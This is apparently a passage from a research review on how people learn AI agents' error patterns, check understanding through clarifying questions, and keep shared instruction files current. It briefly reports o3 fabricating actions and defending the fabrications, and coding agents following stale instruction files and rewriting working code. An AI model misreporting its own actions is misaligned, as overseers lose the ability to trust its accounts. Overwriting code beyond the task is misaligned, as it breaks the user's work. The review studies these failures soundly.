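Suppose the furniture firm's bookkeeper needs the due dates from 1,000 supplier invoices, and can choose between two agents that are each right 90 per cent of the time. The first fails only on the 100 invoices with foreign date formats. If she checks and corrects those, all 1,000 dates are right. The second agent's 100 errors are scattered. Checking 100 invoices at random would catch about ten errors and raise accuracy to 91 per cent. To get every date right, she would have to check all 1,000 invoices.

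Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well people learn such patterns. They use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. In their online game, objects moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button that gave the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for computing. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

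In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, she worked out that the color made no difference. Players in general came closer to the best possible score as they gained experience.

The researchers varied the error pattern, with 25 players in each condition. Players scored higher when one description, such as "red squares", covered all the errors than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible patterns to consider.

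Random errors also made learning harder. When Marvin failed on 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the description and never on others, players still improved. But when it failed on 85 per cent of those objects and 15 per cent of the others, the share of players making the right choice stayed close to half. This may be partly because players had little to gain. For objects that didn't fit the description, accepting Marvin's advice was worth only $0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1$ cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it made no errors on them.

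The game probably makes learning look easier than it is. Bansal and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn. Players also found out immediately whether each decision was right, whereas the bookkeeper finds out only about the invoices she checks, unless a supplier complains. If she stops checking domestic invoices after a good week, she stops learning about them, so it makes sense to keep checking a few at random.

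People can also fail to learn about an agent because they ignore it. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, note that people who disagree with an automated system commonly disregard it and rely on their own judgement. People who do this never find out when the system would have been right.

### Explaining how the system works

An explanation can make people less careful, though it seems quicker than practice. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants wrote a cover letter with one. Half watched a video on how to use it, and the others watched a video more than twice as long that also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions.

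The group that saw the longer video did better on a short test of how well they understood the system. However, their letters needed more corrections per word, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.67), and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word. Everyone had noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people too confident in it.

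The result needs repeating because a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite. In the pilot, 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by people given the fuller explanation were faulty, compared with 22 per cent for the others. The explanation also couldn't have helped anyone predict the mistakes, because they came from the researchers and not from how the assistant works. The paper cites research on adaptive cruise control in which drivers who understood how the system operates were better at overriding unsafe behavior than drivers who only knew how to use it. Explaining how a system works is probably most useful when its errors result from how it works.

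A more direct approach is to tell people where the system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers give users "behavior descriptions", which state how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. For the first invoice agent, one sentence about foreign dates would save the bookkeeper weeks of practice. But somebody has to find the pattern of failures first, and a developer may never test an agent on one furniture firm's invoices.

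### Confidence scores and plan previews

An agent can also state how confident it is in each answer. In Marvin's game, accepting a recommendation pays when the chance $p$ that it is right satisfies

$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.8.$$

If Marvin gave an accurate probability for every object, players could use this rule without learning the error pattern at all.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that, for example, answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. But calibrated scores may not show the bookkeeper which invoices to check, because the first invoice agent could be perfectly calibrated by stating 90 per cent for every invoice. She needs scores that are low for the foreign dates and high for the rest. She can test this by sorting old invoices by score and seeing whether the errors are concentrated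 among the lowest scores. Language models may not produce such scores reliably, since Ali and colleagues found that models often failed to recognise their own uncertainty. People can also misread the scores. Bansal and colleagues cite studies in which people had trouble interpreting probabilities, and even a system's overall accuracy.

A plan preview, in which an agent lists its intended steps before starting, is more useful for predicting what the agent will do unasked and when it will stop than confidence scores, which give little information about either. The manager can see that the agent intends to email the printer, and can ask what it will do if nobody answers.

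Previewing an agent's plan helps only if the reader can spot a bad one. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared plans from language models with plans from conventional planning software. Explanations from the language model helped people judge the plans more accurately but had little effect on their trust in the planner. Letting the model refine its plans showed some potential to raise trust but did not significantly improve people's judgement. The study used a formally defined problem in which each plan was either correct or incorrect, whereas a plan for office work can contain only sensible steps and still omit something important, such as opt-outs made by telephone.

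### Explaining only what differs

A full explanation of a plan mostly repeats what the person already knows. In model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent compares its own model of the task with the model it thinks the person has, and explains only the differences that make its plan look wrong to her. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives an account of the method. If the agent's model is $\Pi^A$ and the person's is $\Pi^H$, the agent looks for the smallest set of corrections $\varepsilon$, taken from the differences between them, such that

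$$\text{the plan is optimal in } \Pi^H + \varepsilon.$$

For example, the agent plans to ask a colleague in support for a list of telephone opt-outs. The manager thinks this wastes time because she believes the agent can open the support system itself. Her mental model and the agent's may also differ on how long merging takes and which file format the printer needs, but neither difference affects this step. The agent therefore says only, "I don't have access to the support system."

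The shortest explanation may stop being enough when the person learns more. Suppose the manager later learns that support emails out a list of opt-outs every Tuesday. The agent's request will look unnecessary again unless she also knows that this week's email is cancelled. An explanation is monotonic if nothing else the agent could tell her from its model would make the plan look wrong again. Here, a monotonic explanation would mention both the lack of access and the cancelled email. It takes longer to read, but the agent won't have to explain its request again when she learns about the weekly email.

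In map-based user studies, people understood explanations of this kind and considered them necessary. The main difficulty is that the original method assumes the agent knows the person's model. A 2018 variant looks for an explanation that works for several models the person might have. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that people who rely on an assistive robot would find it too laborious to spell out everything they believe. Its method uses a language model to predict where the person's model and the robot's differ, based on the person's question and the robot's own data.

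Reconciliation also moves the person towards the agent's model, which is harmful if the agent is wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that each side explain its differences to the other. It covers only cases where both models are correct but incomplete, and it proposes an experiment with people without reporting results. If the manager is sure the agent has access and the agent is sure it doesn't, they need to check the permission settings.

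### Why an agent's account of itself can mislead

People can ask an agent what it did and why, but nothing guarantees that its account matches what happened, because a language model generates that account in the same way as its other answers. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report which found that o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and justified the fabrications elaborately when users challenged it. Newer models may do this less, but a person can't tell from a fluent justification whether it is true.

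Training may make the problem worse. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which training on human ratings made a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. They also cite studies of programmers who checked generated code only by asking the model to explain it. If the model misunderstood the task, its explanation may repeat the misunderstanding.

A log written by the software that runs an agent's tools is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own account. If an agent tells a bookkeeper that it opened all 1,000 invoices but the log lists 640, she should believe the log. To find out why the agent did something, she can change one detail and run the job again. If the agent says it rejected an invoice because the total was wrong, but still rejects it after she corrects the total, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Some agents give different answers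 to the same request, so she should run both versions a few times. She can still use the agent's explanation to decide what to test.

### How users picture agents

People who use agents often base their expectations on something familiar. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who built and used systems in which several agents work together. Some described the agents as a team of experts, with one as product manager and another as engineer. One interviewee compared them to the trades on a building site, and to a shop's front and back office. Others thought of them as software components, with one input and a predictable output.

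Each picture leads to different expectations. Someone who hires a plumber and an electrician can assume that they won't both make the same mistake, but two agents with different job titles may run on the same language model and share its weaknesses. Someone who pictures agents as software may expect them to behave consistently, which they often don't. The interviewees described agents that passed errors on to one another or got stuck in loops, sometimes until a person noticed. Some interviewees wanted fixed points at which a person would step in. The study covers a few enthusiasts at one company, most of them using prototypes or internal tools, so it doesn't show how common these pictures are.

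People's own expertise also seems to affect how they treat an agent. According to *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), software developers treated an agent as an expert partner when they thought it knew more than they did, and as a tool or at most a junior partner when they themselves knew more. This is reasonable, but people may then defer most where they are least able to check the agent's work. The developers also knew that agents are poor at learning on the job, something they would expect even of a junior colleague.

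Matthews and colleagues argue that whether people see an agent as a tool or a teammate also affects how they handle disagreement. If the agent disputes a due date and the bookkeeper sees it as a tool, she will check the invoice and how the agent read it. If she sees it as a teammate, she may feel that it is being unsupportive and take a technical problem personally. The theory is preliminary, and Matthews and colleagues say that evidence on humanlike conflicts with AI is limited.

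Little research has examined which error patterns people can learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published seven years after Marvin's game, notes that few studies have compared different patterns. Findings from the wider literature are hard to combine because, as Sanchez and colleagues point out, some researchers interview people, some ask them to draw the system, and others ask them to predict what it will do. These methods can give different results for the same person, since someone who draws an agent very badly may still know exactly when to check its work.

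### What an update does to this knowledge

Improving an agent can make the team's work worse if the user doesn't know how the agent's mistakes have changed. Suppose an update raises the first invoice agent's accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent. It now reads every foreign date correctly but makes 50 mistakes on domestic invoices. The bookkeeper doesn't know this, so she checks the 100 foreign dates as usual and sends off the rest unchecked. The accuracy of the finished work falls from 100 to 95 per cent.

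In a companion study, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate update can indeed hurt a team in this way. They measure the backward compatibility of an update as

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}.$$

The old invoice agent got 900 dates right, and the new one gets 850 of those right, so $C$ is about 94 per cent. An update that fixed half of the foreign dates and changed nothing else would be equally accurate but fully compatible.

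| Version | Agent alone | Compatibility | After she checks the foreign dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old** | 90% | – | 100% |
| **New, errors moved** | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| **New, half the date errors fixed** | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors. A larger penalty protects more of what users have learned, but may make the model somewhat less accurate. The measure counts every new error equally, though new errors do the most harm in cases people have stopped checking. If the bookkeeper checks all the foreign dates, a new error there does her little harm. A developer whose model serves many kinds of users can't easily know which cases each has learned to trust.

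Frequent releases also make an agent's habits less worth learning. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor. Suppose the bookkeeper needs three hours of extra checking to learn an agent's error pattern, and knowing the pattern then saves her half an hour a week. If a new version changes the pattern every ten weeks, she gains two hours per version. If it changes every five weeks, she loses half an hour per version.

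Some of what she knows will still hold after an update. Which folders the agent can open depends largely on the firm's settings, and an error in a large invoice costs the same whichever version makes it. She can check what has changed by running a set of old invoices with verified dates through each new version. She should look for invoices that have gone from right to wrong, because these could increase even if the overall score rises. About 50 domestic invoices would give her a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the new errors. One error would show that her old routine is no longer safe, but it wouldn't reveal the new pattern of errors. If the provider allows it, she can stay on the old version until the urgent invoices are done.

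## Checking understanding in conversation

The bookkeeper can see from old invoices how an agent's mistakes have changed, but to find out whether it has understood what she wants today, she mostly has to talk to it. Clark and Brennan described how people check their understanding in conversation, and later researchers sorted what people say into observable moves called grounding acts.

### Four moves

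Suppose the bookkeeper tells her agent, "Draft reminders to the customers who are late paying." This is a presentation. The agent asks for clarification on whether "late" means past the due date or past the firm's 14-day grace period. She says past the grace period, and the agent replies that 23 customers are late, starting with the Hartley Hotel. She makes a repair by saying, "Not the Hartley. We're still arguing about that delivery." The agent says it will leave out the Hartley and one other customer with an open complaint, which leaves 21. She accepts this by telling it to go ahead.

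The exchange takes about a minute. Its most useful part is the agent's remark about the other customer, which gave her evidence that the agent had understood her reason, because it applied that reason to someone she hadn't mentioned. Repeating "not the Hartley" would have shown only that the agent had received her words.

An agent that skips these steps might reply that it understands, draft 58 reminders, covering everyone past the due date, and add a telephone script and some advice on cash flow. She sees the number and explains the grace period. The agent apologises and produces 23 reminders, including one to the Hartley. She has now read two sets of drafts and still has to correct the second, and nothing has reminded her of the other complaint.

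### How often models skipped them

The first measurements used models that are now several generations old. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered English teaching, emotional support and requests for charitable donations. At each turn by the teacher, supporter or fundraiser, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and generated the next message. On average, its messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than the person's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the support and donation conversations, its messages never contained a clarifying question, though people rarely asked one either (in 3 per cent and 0.3 per cent of turns, respectively).

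*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real use from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, whose users share their chats with OpenAI models in return for free access. For comparison, the researchers used MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn with a grounding act. Three of the researchers also labelled ten dialogues from each source by hand, and the model's labels agreed with theirs reasonably well (macro F1 of 0.75, where 1 is perfect).

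The AI assistants asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, and their users in 6 per cent of theirs. The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the people playing assistants.

The AI assistants and the human assistants in MultiWOZ both clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns. But rewordings and corrections made up about 23 per cent of users' turns with the AI assistants and 7 per cent with the human ones. Part of that gap may come from the tasks, since MultiWOZ's errands, such as booking a hotel, leave less room for misunderstanding than an open request to a chatbot. The 2023 study is better evidence that a person would have asked more questions, because in it the model and the person replied to the same conversation.

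Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start, but 0.30 if the user's previous turn had dealt with one. In Bing Chat it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. A badly handled correction could cause this, but so could a difficult request that would need several corrections with any assistant. Some users started again, and among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7 per cent of sessions began by rewording or correcting a request from the previous half hour.

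Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. If the user would probably have to correct the assistant, clarify something or ask for more after a request, a model gets credit for asking a suitable question. Otherwise, it gets credit for just answering. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The average score was 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from choosing responses at random. The models did the right thing on 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question and on 2 per cent of the others. All the models more or less answered every request immediately, which would score about 25 per cent because about a quarter of the requests need no question.

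Some of the benchmark's expected responses are debatable. For example, it treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but many people who ask that would be happy with a short list of causes. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

Somewhat newer models seem to ask more readily, at least when they have a tool for it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models from late 2025 on simulated office tasks with missing information and let them ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came, on average, 43 and 50 per cent of the way through their actions, respectively. By then, the bookkeeper's agent could have drafted half of the wrong reminders. *CONTRA* (October 2026) still said that methods that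 let the coding agent decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

When a model doesn't ask clarifying questions, users can't always make up for it by correcting the model afterward. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested how five models respond when a user signals a problem with an answer. Some resisted almost every correction, including appropriate ones, while others readily accepted misleading ones. A model can also acknowledge a correction without acting on it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found only a modest mismatch overall between what Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash acknowledged and what they acted on, but the mismatch was clearer in coding tasks, where later work builds on early assumptions.

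### Why training on single replies discourages questions

Raters who see only single replies can undervalue questions. In a 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues found a similar bias in UltraFeedback, a set of synthetic preferences used to train models. Questions appeared in 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies and 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones.

The researchers also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. Supervised training on sample conversations had no measurable effect on how well its grounding acts matched people's. Preference training made the match worse as it went on, with a correlation of about −0.8 between training steps and the match. A group of models trained on real human ratings showed a similar decline and produced 7 to 12 per cent fewer grounding acts. This is fairly good evidence about small models and the training methods of 2023, but developers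 have changed their methods since.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mechanism with a request for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A is a complete program, but it also converts the text to lower case and drops common words such as "the", which the user didn't ask for. Reply B asks the user about these choices. A model that judges helpfulness scores A higher because A looks more thorough. An automatic test of the code gives both replies zero, since A's program is wrong and B has no program. B scores clearly higher only when the scoring includes the next few turns, in which the user answers and the assistant writes a program that works.

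Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. In the 2023 study, such an instruction raised GPT-3.5's follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations from 11 to 42 per cent of its turns, well above the human rate of 28 per cent. The model also began to ask clarifying questions, but its choices of when to ask them agreed with people's slightly less than chance would predict.

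### Predicting when to ask, and training models to do it

One remedy is to leave the assistant unchanged and train a second model to predict when the assistant should ask a question. Shaikh and colleagues took labelled WildChat conversations and inserted a marker after each user message to show what the user did next, such as correct the assistant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these conversations to predict the marker from a new request, before the assistant replies. The system then adds an instruction to ask for clarification if the predicted marker is a correction, or to ask a follow-up question if the user is predicted to want to take the answer further.

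With this help, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54 per cent on RIFTS, about twice as much as the other models. But the forecaster is weak on ordinary conversations. Given one request that led to a correction and one that didn't, it would tell which was which only about 61 per cent of the time. It does better on RIFTS partly because the researchers built the benchmark from requests that forecasters of the same kind had classified correctly and with the most confidence.

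Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, instead train the model to ask better questions. GPT-4 first writes short descriptions of imaginary people. For each person and each everyday request, it also writes an ideal answer using that description. The model in training, Mistral 7B, sees only the request. It puts up to three questions to another model that plays the person, and it does this ten times for each pair. The researchers keep the conversation $s$ that gives the highest value of

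$$\log p_0(g \mid t, s),$$

where $t$ is the request, $g$ is the ideal answer and $p_0$ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. So if the person is vegetarian, a question that brings this out makes the ideal pasta recipe more probable and scores well. The researchers then train the original model on the best conversations, together with answers that the current model writes after them, and repeat the process.

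After two rounds of training, the model gave answers that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's 72 per cent of the time, though no real users took part. When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model on the questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and only asked more questions. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers, it learned to make up personal details. They also gave the original model the trained model's conversations, and its answers won at most 57 per cent of the time. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning to use what the person said, rather than from the questions.

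CollabLLM rewards any kind of reply, whether a question, a draft or a suggestion, by what happens afterwards. For each possible reply $m$, GPT-4o-mini plays the user, who has a hidden goal, and the conversation continues for a few turns. The reward is the average score of these continuations:

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,S_{\text{task}} + S_{\text{judge}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{length},\, 1)\,\right].$$

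$S_{\text{task}}$ measures the final result, for example by whether the code works. $S_{\text{judge}}$ is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The last term penalises long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Training then makes high-reward replies more likely. Wu and colleagues found that simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between the benefit and the computation required.

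In simulated tests, CollabLLM performed an average of 18.5 per cent better than the same base model instructed to ask questions. The absolute gains were small because the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, was weak. For example, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent. In a study with 201 people writing short documents, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the base model. Every participant had to take at least eight turns, which probably favoured a model trained for long conversations.

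A separate test measured how often models asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous and when it was clear.

| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 15% | 4% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, untrained** | 16% | 10% |
| **CollabLLM** | 53% | 28% |

CollabLLM asked far more often when it should, but it also asked more often when it shouldn't. A standard statistic, $d'$, measures how well a model tells the two cases apart, separately from how readily it asks. On these figures, $d'$ is about 0.3 for the untrained model, 0.66 for CollabLLM and 0.69 for GPT-4o. Training improved the small model's judgement, but only to the level of GPT-4o, which asked much less often. In the test reported for *CLEAT* (2026), a more recent training method, the trained model asked for clarification on 86 per cent of vague requests and made the right decision about whether to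 ask in 84 per cent of all cases. With some other methods, models asked about as often but made the right decision considerably less often.

In a small test by Jo and colleagues, STaR-GATE asked generic questions and CollabLLM still finished too early. Their reward formulas may help explain why. STaR-GATE's formula has no penalty for asking questions. CollabLLM's simulated user starts with a definite goal, such as an existing article to reproduce, so its training includes few users who haven't made up their minds.

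### Feeling understood and being understood

If training produces an agent that asks good questions and uses the answers, the person may check its work less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half the participants answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half got it straight away.

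Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the assistant could ask about. In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. Every participant worked through three scenarios. The assistant's recommendation met all the requirements in one scenario and broke one requirement in each of the other two. For example, it might recommend a lock that the participant could install themselves, as they had asked, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the error by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

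| | No questions | Two questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7)** | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
| **Time spent reviewing the recommendation** | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | 0.003 |
| **Correct recommendations accepted unchanged** | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| **Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged** | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| **Planted errors named in a request for changes** | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |

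The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the questions had no effect. The fall in errors named was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, so it could easily be due to chance. People who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, but their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. Without questions, the assistant chose between the options at random, so participants had more reason to ask for something different. When it asked questions first, requests based on personal preference fell from 19 to 11 per cent of recommendations. Acceptance also rose about as much for correct recommendations as for faulty ones, so people became more willing to accept recommendations in general. The figures don't suggest that they became worse at telling the two apart.

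It is more worrying that participants who answered questions named the error less often when it was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (23 per cent of the time) than when it was in a part it hadn't asked about (37 per cent). The higher figure is almost the same as for people who got no questions. A participant who has just said that she wants to fit the lock herself, and sees a lock she can fit herself, may feel this part is settled. The assistant understood her preference, but that doesn't show that it checked the delivery date.

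Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the conversation made people less cautious or whether seeing their own choices in the recommendation reassured them. In practice, the two usually occur together. Participants also had nothing personal at stake, and might have checked more carefully if they had been spending their own money.

The experiment fixed the number of errors in advance, whereas in real use good questions should prevent some. In the table, participants accepted 52 per cent of faulty recommendations unchanged when the assistant asked questions and 39 per cent when it did not. At those rates, questions would need to cut the number of faulty recommendations by a quarter ($1 - 39/52 = 0.25$) to keep the number accepted from rising. They could easily do that if they resolved a real ambiguity, but probably not if they mainly made the assistant seem attentive.

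### A procedure for asking

Before asking a question, the agent should look for the answer in the files it can open. If the answer isn't there, the agent can estimate whether getting it is worth the interruption, as REVOIR does. *CONTRA* has a more concrete test for code, which is to generate programs based on different possible answers and treat the question as worth asking if the programs behave differently. The bookkeeper's agent can do the same by listing the late customers under both meanings of "late". It has no reason to ask if the lists are identical, but if one has 58 names and the other 23, it should ask before drafting anything, because every draft depends on the answer. It may find other problems, such as an open complaint, only after it starts, and should raise them before doing work that depends on them.

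Two or three questions are probably enough for a job of this size. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about software tasks, favouring questions that were relevant and that the user could answer. The bookkeeper can say whether the grace period counts, but she may not know which field in the accounting software records it. The model asked an average of 3.0 questions and matched the 36.8 per cent success rate that GPT-5 reached with 5.1. Asking more questions brought no improvement and sometimes made the results worse. Offering options with their drawbacks also helps. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, each question had two options, each with a benefit and a downside, and only 17 per cent of participants agreed that answering took extra effort.

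Once the agent has its answers, it should state its understanding specifically enough to reveal a mistake, for example by replying "23 customers, starting with the Hartley Hotel" rather than "Understood". The bookkeeper can also ask about a case they haven't discussed, such as whether a customer who is ten days late will get a reminder. *SWE-Clar* (2026) uses a more formal version of this check, scoring a coding agent's answers to questions about the requirements separately from the software it writes. If the bookkeeper later corrects the agent, she should check the drafts, because an apology doesn't show that the agent has changed them.

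When the work is finished, the agent should go through each fixed requirement, including those on topics it asked about, and say how it checked it or that it couldn't. Zheng and colleagues suggest extra automatic checks on those topics, since people are least likely to find the errors there. They also warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people even less careful.

The agent can end by giving the bookkeeper one specific thing to check, such as whether any of the 21 customers has paid since Tuesday. Earlier studies found that such prompts made people less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI, though people tended to dislike them. Nobody in this experiment received one, so it is uncertain how much of the lost checking it would restore. It makes sense to keep these prompts for cases where a mistake would be serious, because a bookkeeper who gets one with every batch of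 reminders will soon click through without looking.

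## Keeping understanding current in long-running work

When the bookkeeper tells her agent to go ahead, they agree about 21 customers on one afternoon. Two weeks later, some of those customers have paid, the firm may have changed its grace period, and the agent may be working in a new session that contains none of the conversation. People usually deal with this by keeping a shared goal file, plan or folder of notes. But the wording of these files stays the same while the work changes, and the files often leave out the reasons for decisions. A person and an agent can understand "leave out custom orders" in the same way, but only the person knows that she wrote the rule for last month's report.

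### Three teams and their shared files

Lindley and colleagues studied this problem in three settings. They use the term "coordination continuity" for how far collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work goes on.

| Setting | People | Material |
|---|---|---|
| **A scientific team working with biological data** | Four participants, March to June 2026 | Six interviews, five observed working sessions, chat transcripts |
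| **A machine-learning research team** | Seven participants, February to June 2026 | A workshop, seven interviews, a follow-up survey |
| **The "Assembly", the researchers' own shared repository** | The researchers themselves, March to October 2026 | Their reflections and notes, meeting transcripts, the repository's history |

The scientific team kept its slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work in a repository that people and agents could both read. Before an analysis, the team often ran a "question loop", in which an agent asked structured questions one at a time and the team worked out the answers together. Once, three colleagues gave three different answers to the same question, although they all had access to the repository. The loop revealed the disagreement, but much of the discussion that settled it never reached the agent or the written specification. When team members passed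 on code that an agent had written, the next person often learned what the code did but not why.

The machine-learning team relied on meetings, with quarterly objectives, two-week work cycles and weekly discussions. Between meetings, people believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities or of what would count as success. They often discovered these differences only at the next meeting. Members also reported that agents increased the amount of code and analysis, which widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood.

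In the Assembly, the researchers wrote their goals in files that agents read first. Their thinking changed in meetings and while they edited drafts, but they often didn't update the goal files. Every agent had access to the newer thinking through the repository's meeting transcripts, which numbered 186 by the time of writing, but nobody had a reliable way to correct the outdated goals.

Lindley and colleagues derive a four-stage cycle from these cases and earlier research. People and agents build a basis for action, act on it, drift apart in how they interpret it, and rebuild it. Drift can be harmless or even useful. It matters most at what the researchers call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on a record that may no longer hold and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. To judge the record then, people need to know its status, such as whether a goal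 is current or historical and whether the team accepts it. That status can differ between colleagues.

The researchers have not tested the framework prospectively, for example by comparing teams that use it with teams that don't. The studies are small, AI tools helped to analyse the two team studies, and the third case is the researchers' own working environment. The studies are good evidence that these failures happen in teams that are trying hard to avoid them, but they can't show how common the failures are or whether the cycle helps.

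### Instruction files for coding agents

Software projects offer better measurements because many contain a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of every session. The file typically gives commands, conventions and an overview of the project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help, using 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a smaller open model.

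Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, and files that the agents generated for themselves lowered it by 0.5 per cent on the popular projects and 2 per cent on the others. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files increased the cost of a task by 20 to 23 per cent, and the developers' files by up to 19 per cent, because the agents explored and tested more. The agents followed the instructions; for example, they used one tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But an overview of the project didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness, though it covered only three projects and could have missed an improvement of up to 10 to 15 percentage points.

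An overview probably adds little because an agent can work out a project's layout by looking at it, though not the reasons that nobody wrote down. These experiments provide little evidence about the value of recording reasons, since they scored the code by automated tests and, for the 138 tasks, used an AI model to write detailed descriptions that removed most of the ambiguity.

Because agents follow instruction files, an outdated line can do damage. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects where the instruction file required one convention and the existing code consistently used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file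 anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu think this happens because the file reaches the model as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text in a web page can't redirect them. The problem was largely solved by a sentence in the user's own settings telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever code and documentation disagreed, and to report every inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4 to 91 per cent, and the rewriting stopped. However, the file was the outdated source in every project. If a team has adopted a new convention but hasn't yet changed its code, the same sentence would make the agent copy the old convention, so someone still has to decide which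 source takes precedence for each kind of question.

Outdated context files seem to be common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a check of 356 projects, 23 per cent of which had context files with outdated references to the code. Xu and Wu cite a study of company projects in which developers never modified 73.8 per cent of such files after adding them. *Agent READMEs* (2025), by contrast, found that developers often edit theirs. The samples differ, but even frequently edited files can still be outdated, because developers rarely delete old instructions when they add new ones.

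### Losing track over a conversation

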